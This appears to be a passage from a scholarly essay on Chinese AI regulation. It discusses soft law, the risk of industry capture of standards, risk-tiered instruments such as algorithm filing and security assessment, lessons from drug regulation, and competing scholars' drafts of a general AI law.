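In *论软法的实施机制* (2024), Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, argues that soft law binds by persuasion, so a norm can deserve obedience and still have little effect. AI ethics norms are vague, scattered and overlapping, and companies have weak reasons to follow them. Shen would keep them because they are quick to make, easy to adapt and usable across borders, but would support them with pressure, incentives, technical methods, benchmarks and links to binding law. For instance, if public buyers accepted only systems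 that had passed a serious review, a company would have a commercial reason to take the committee seriously. Shen's explanation goes further than Zhao's, because a committee with a clear task can still approve everything if its employer loses money whenever it objects.

### Cooperative governance and the risk of capture

Standards and ethics reviews both rely on companies for knowledge and part of the work, which makes them examples of cooperative governance. Chinese scholars had already discussed this idea for medicines, Song's older field. Tang Minhao, a former deputy head of Shanghai's food and drug regulator, argued in *药品安全* (2015) that drug rules lagged behind practice and that companies, industry associations and independent bodies took too little part in regulation. Tang wanted these groups to form a network that shared the work with the state. Tang thanked Song for help with the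 article, so Song knew the debate but may not have agreed with every proposal.

In a 2009 article on China's standards system, quoted by Chen Wei, Song wrote that in Western countries non-governmental bodies write standards first, and that market competition makes them effective without state force. If one company dominates the drafting of a voluntary standard, its rivals can still try to win customers with another, but they have to comply if a Chinese agency makes the standard a legal duty.

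Capture is a serious risk in AI because the companies employ many of the engineers who understand the systems. A company on a drafting committee could argue for a test that its own model already passes, or a labelling method that would be expensive only for its competitors. Outsiders may have little time to object. The industry ministry (MIIT) allowed two weeks for comment on its draft plan for AI standards, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). A large company can respond in that time, but a patients' group may not be able to find an engineer to read the draft before the deadline.

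Chen Wei's division of the drafting work could help. Experts assess the facts of a risk, and the public takes part only in deciding how much risk to accept. Some pollutants have no safe concentration, so any limit on them is a value judgment. Setting an acceptable error rate for a diagnostic model is also partly a value judgment, and companies have no special authority to make it. The division offers less protection at the factual stage, because a company may hold the only good test data and Chen Wei would exclude the public from that stage.

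Other proposals deal with procedure. Zeng, Liang and Zhang, in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* (2024), want set procedures for drafting soft law, and supervision of how organisations carry it out. The legality check that Tang and Wu propose would catch a standard that violated basic rights, but probably not a lawful one that favoured its main author. Mandatory standards are already reviewed, generally at least every five years, but that is a long time in AI. Song and Meng's proposal to involve enforcement officers in designing government systems could be adapted here, because a drafting committee also needs independent people who can check the companies' claims.

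*论人工智能标准与法律协同治理体系之构建* recommends that the market develop AI standards independently, with a dedicated national body and pilot projects to connect them with law. Capture of any one standard would matter less as long as companies could choose among several. That advantage would disappear if a regulator cited one of them in a binding rule without checking who wrote it and which competitors it shut out.

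## Risk tiers, regulatory instruments and the dispute over a general AI law

A national standard can specify how to test a diagnostic model, but someone must first decide whether the model needs a licence, a filing or no official attention. Song (2025), in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, asks how law should control that decision. He takes most of his examples from food, medicines, mines and animal disease, and treats AI as one of several new fields where the same risk-tiering method applies.

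### How Song would sort risks

Song defines risk, roughly, as the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. He thinks a uniform rule for all risks breaches equal treatment because it treats different risks the same way. His main legal argument for risk tiers is proportionality. A measure must help to achieve its aim, burden people no more than an equally effective alternative would, and do no more damage than the public interest behind it can justify. Requiring a licence for a film recommender would fail the second test if a filing requirement worked as well. Song also argues for tiers on practical grounds, because agencies can't remove every risk and need a defensible way of choosing which to tackle first.

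Song divides the work of defining risk tiers between the legislature and the agencies. A statute should set the framework in indeterminate legal concepts such as "degree of risk", and agencies should turn these into detailed criteria, because current technical knowledge may later prove wrong. The more a tier restricts people's basic rights, the more precise the statute has to be. Song names no regulator for AI, but he gives an example from biotechnology. The Biosecurity Law divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, and requires the science, health and agriculture ministries to draw up the lists with other departments. This suggests that he would leave the classification of AI risks to the ministries that know the field.

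This system shifts some discretion from the inspectors who handle individual cases to the people who write the criteria. Song therefore wants agencies to follow the procedure for major administrative decisions, including public participation and expert review, when they write the criteria. An AI company may benefit more from commenting on the draft criteria than from a hearing years later.

The criteria should combine fairly fixed factors, such as product type and number of users, with changeable ones, such as staff training and past violations, and give each factor a weight. China's scheme for underground mines gives 30 points to inherent risk, 30 to safety equipment, 25 to management, 15 to staff and 12 to positive incentives. The weights also influence behaviour. Suppose two companies sell similar software for sorting hospital patients, and only one of them records errors and corrects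 them quickly. Their fixed factors would be the same, but an agency could rate the careless company as riskier and inspect it more often.

Song doesn't think science alone can set the tiers. Citing his own 2024 article on regulatory structure in AI legislation, he notes that the European Union treats AI for biometric identification, welfare benefits, credit scoring and the courts as high-risk because it affects dignity, privacy, equality and access to a remedy. He would also give some weight to public feeling about a risk. This is hard to reconcile with his warning against overreaction, since public anger over one scandal could move a chatbot into a higher tier.

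Song matches the level of risk to the instrument and the effort of inspection:

| Risk | Main instruments | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| High | Licences and bans | More frequent and targeted |
| Medium | No separate instrument | Random checks at the normal rate |
| Low | Filing, disclosure and self-regulation | Normally only on a tip-off, an order from above or a legal requirement |

The middle row leaves a gap for the many AI services that are neither trivial nor dangerous enough to need a licence. Song comes closest to filling this gap when he mentions that local AI rules in Shanghai and Shenzhen favour disclosure for both medium-risk and low-risk products.

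He also identifies three weaknesses in the whole approach. Companies may look after whatever earns points and neglect the rest. Regulators may forget the low tier, where small risks can build up into a systemic one. Fixed scores leave less room for the negotiation that cooperative governance depends on. Song proposes improving the indicators and keeping light measures, such as guidance and occasional inspections, for low-risk activities. He adds that a tier mainly sets priorities and doesn't decide individual cases.

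### What companies submit and what agencies check

China's current regulatory instruments for AI only partly follow this scheme. Article 23 of the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which Song cites as an example of tiering, requires regulators to grade services by factors such as influence on public opinion, number of users and importance of the data, but it doesn't specify how to weight them. The duties to file an algorithm and assess its security depend mainly on the first factor. These duties apply to recommendation services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", as the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. For deep synthesis, both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer the service must file.

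Algorithm filing requires a company to enter its details in an online system within ten working days of launching a recommendation service. The company describes the service and the type of algorithm, and attaches a self-assessment report and a text for publication. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register them and issue a number, which the company must display. The regulator can check whether the description is complete much more easily than whether it is true. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, also criticises filing because the required contents are unclear, there is no proper mechanism for disclosing them, and lawyers disagree about its legal nature. Liu would treat filing as an administrative fact, which roughly means that it records something without changing anyone's rights. On that view, a company whose filing is rejected may struggle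 to find a decision it can challenge.

Song recommends filing for low risks, whereas Chinese regulators use it for the services that worry them most. One likely reason is that a departmental rule can't create a licence. For public chatbots, filing now differs little from licensing, because regulators in practice expect providers to register before launch. This raises the legal question of whether the filing requirement is in effect a licence. Software that ranks job applicants inside a company may not need to be filed because it has no influence on public opinion, even though it can deprive people of their livelihood.

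Under rules from 2018, a company can carry out its own **security assessment** or hire an outside body to do it, then sends a report to the internet regulator and the police. The report covers matters such as security staff, user identity checks, stored logs and the handling of illegal content. Officials review the report and can follow up with a visit. For generative AI, technical requirements issued in February 2024 added tests of the model's answers. Reviewers had to use at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. These tests measure unlawful or offensive content reasonably well, but a hospital would learn very little from them about wrong diagnoses. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, writing in the symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, says companies also find that the assessment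 overlaps with ethics review. Cheng wants the AI law to create a single system of assessment.

Providers put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They submit material about their labels when they file an algorithm, and platforms check the metadata of what users upload. A screenshot removes the hidden label. Someone who runs an open model at home to deceive people has no reason to add a label at all.

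**Inspection and penalties.** Companies must keep logs and give inspectors technical help. In December 2024, the State Council's general office told ministries to set up graded inspection by June 2025, a policy Song supports. He describes a Dutch system that inspects fully compliant food companies every two years and those with a violation every year, and puts companies with three or more violations under strict control or closes them. An AI model is harder to judge by inspection than a kitchen, because the version an inspector sees may have changed by the following week.

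Under the algorithm provisions, a company that refuses to correct a fault faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, unless it has also broken a statute with heavier penalties. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but the regulator can also make the company stop updating its information, which would hurt it much more.

### What drug regulation offers

Song knows these problems from drug regulation. Under the Drug Administration Law, a company needs approval before it sells a drug and must then watch for adverse reactions and manage the risks. It needs fresh approval for a major change in how it makes the drug, but only has to file or report other changes. Song uses this provision as an example of classification, and mentions the duty to inspect high-risk drugs more closely. He also notes that the least risky class of medical devices needs only a filing.

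He compares these examples with AI but does not argue that AI should go through drug-style approval. The comparison is limited because a drug has a fixed composition and trials test it against a stated illness, while a general-purpose model has no single use and its developer can alter it long after release. A company whose approved software helps sort patients in March may replace the underlying model in April, and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

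The drug law's treatment of changes is still useful here. An agency could require new tests for major updates to a model and a simple report for the rest. Defining "major" would be hard, because a small amount of new training can change behaviour that nobody thought to test. The agency would therefore have to judge an update by how it changed the model's results on a set of important tasks, rather than by how much the developer altered. Song's view that instruments should change with the risk supports this kind of follow-up, though he doesn't work it out for AI.

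Monitoring after release is easier to transfer from drug regulation to AI. A regulator could collect reports of serious AI failures, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. However, harm from AI may be harder to notice than a side effect. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software was involved.

### Two drafts of a general law

The strictest measures in Song's scheme need a legal basis that ranks above departmental rules, which is one practical argument for a general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared and summarises two drafts by scholars.

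Zhang Linghan took part in one of them, the scholars' draft by a group from several universities. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), Zhang argues for a law that aims to promote development and resembles the general part of a civil code. It would state common principles and institutions, and lawmakers would add to the system as the technology settled. Zhang thinks this suits both the uncertainty of AI and China's position in international competition.

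In the 2024 symposium, Zhang explained how the scholars' draft puts this into practice. It exempts scientific research and free open-source AI, and reserves special supervision for "critical AI" (关键人工智能). The term covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to assess and disclose risks and prepare for emergencies. The authority would revise the tiers as technology and its uses changed. The draft also gives individuals rights to equality, information, privacy and refusal, and would relieve compliant companies of some administrative and criminal liability.

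The other text is the Model Law, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhou Hui of the Academy described version 2.0 in the same symposium. The drafters avoided general risk tiers because they feared that vague criteria would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. A company would need a permit for any development or service on a "negative list". Outside the list, companies would have to file a service only once it reached a certain number of users, and would not have to file for development alone.

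Suppose a start-up offers a maths tutor built on someone else's model. Under the Model Law, it could tell from the list and its number of users whether it needed a permit or a filing. Under the scholars' draft, it might need legal advice to judge whether its service had a "major" effect on pupils.

Song's article contrasts general clauses, which let an agency adapt to new facts, with long lists, which are clear and limit officials' discretion but are slow to change. A list seems better for permits, because a company needs to know in advance whether it may operate. The threshold based on user numbers is a weaker idea. A model that helps fifty laboratories design dangerous organisms would have very few users, so it would be covered only if it were on the list.

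The Model Law would also give one national authority the main responsibility for AI, to prevent the duplication that Zhou describes with the Chinese idiom "nine dragons managing the water". Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, agree that it is unclear who regulates AI but would prefer central and local bodies to share the work. Companies could find the right office more easily if there were a single authority, but it would still need health officials to judge medical AI.

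Nothing indicates that Song influenced either draft. The symposium contributors don't cite him, and his 2025 article doesn't cite the drafts.

### The case against risk tiers

Several scholars doubt that anyone can sensibly grade AI by risk. Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径*, objects that AI risks are hard to assess and classify, and that managing risk can mean allowing some harm. Lin would treat AI law partly as science law, which respects researchers' autonomy and builds ethics into their work, and partly as law on applications. For applications, Lin proposes new individual rights and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under supervision before lawmakers settle the rules.

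*人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024) criticizes the European risk tiers as unscientific and rigid, and attributes these flaws to the attempt to regulate all AI risks in one way. It recommends separate rules for each setting, aimed at whoever uses the AI or at the product that contains it. The state would regulate the underlying systems only to protect national security and major public safety, and would otherwise let their providers regulate themselves. Courts would address much of the remaining commercial harm by awarding compensation after it occurs.

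This is a good objection to a single tier for a whole model, since the same language model can write a birthday poem or advise on a drug dose. It is a weaker objection to Song's approach, whose factors include the type of activity and the people it affects. An agency that writes separate rules for hospitals, schools and banks will still have to rank risks within each field to decide which systems to inspect first. Compensation after the event is a poor substitute where the harm is irreversible or the victim can't identify its cause. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* (2024) defends tiers as proportionate, as Song does, and proposes adding sandboxes that excuse companies from some duties while they experiment.

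More recently, *中国人工智能立法* (2026) criticizes lists of risks for treating AI as one thing and overlooking differences in what systems can do. It distinguishes a system's "capability" (能) from its "intelligence" (智), traces many risks to a mismatch between the two, and argues that regulation should fit both to the task. The definition of critical AI in the scholars' draft already takes some account of capability. But any fixed threshold of this kind will soon be outdated, which supports Song's preference for leaving the details to an agency.

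### Whether to legislate now

Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, thinks conditions aren't yet fully right for a unified AI law. Legislators are still changing how they think about AI, and law can respond to technology only to a limited extent and after a delay. Mei also thinks a unified law for a new field should offer something new and systematic, which in this case would have to be based on deep learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines. Neither foundation is ready, because ideas such as transparency and accountability don't yet form a coherent theory while the algorithm remains a black box, and the technology's course is too uncertain for a complete legal view of how people and machines should relate.

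Mei sets a high standard. Legislatures may well have to wait to pass a law that transforms legal theory, but they can specify which agency can demand a safety test and how a company can appeal without first solving the black box problem. They regulated medicines long before anyone could explain how all of them worked.

A more practical argument for waiting is that narrow rules are easier to correct. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024) recommends small, quick steps and warns that a uniform law could do lasting damage. It also criticizes China's frequent practice of regulating AI as information content, which suits chatbots much better than factory robots. Deng Jianpeng and Ma Wenjie (2024), in *人工智能"逐案设法"治理模式的优化*, would keep the present case-by-case method but add soft law and regular evaluation of the rules. Experience with driverless cars and financial AI gives this method some support, as local pilots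 in both fields developed into national standards, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*.

Delaying legislation also has drawbacks. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage but could let regulation fall behind until AI causes accidents or even disasters. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) finds that scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice, and proposes a dedicated law built around public trust. Small companies probably suffer most from the duplication. Cheng reports that many of them know little about the current rules, and proposes letting them file less information through a simpler procedure.

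Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024) suggest a compromise in *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开*, in which separate statutes on industrial promotion and technical standards would support a basic law. Cheng similarly wants broad provisions in the AI law and details in laws on particular industries. On Song's principles, broad provisions would be enough for filing and guidance, but if the law also allowed bans or licences, the legislature would have to state fairly precisely which dangers justified them.
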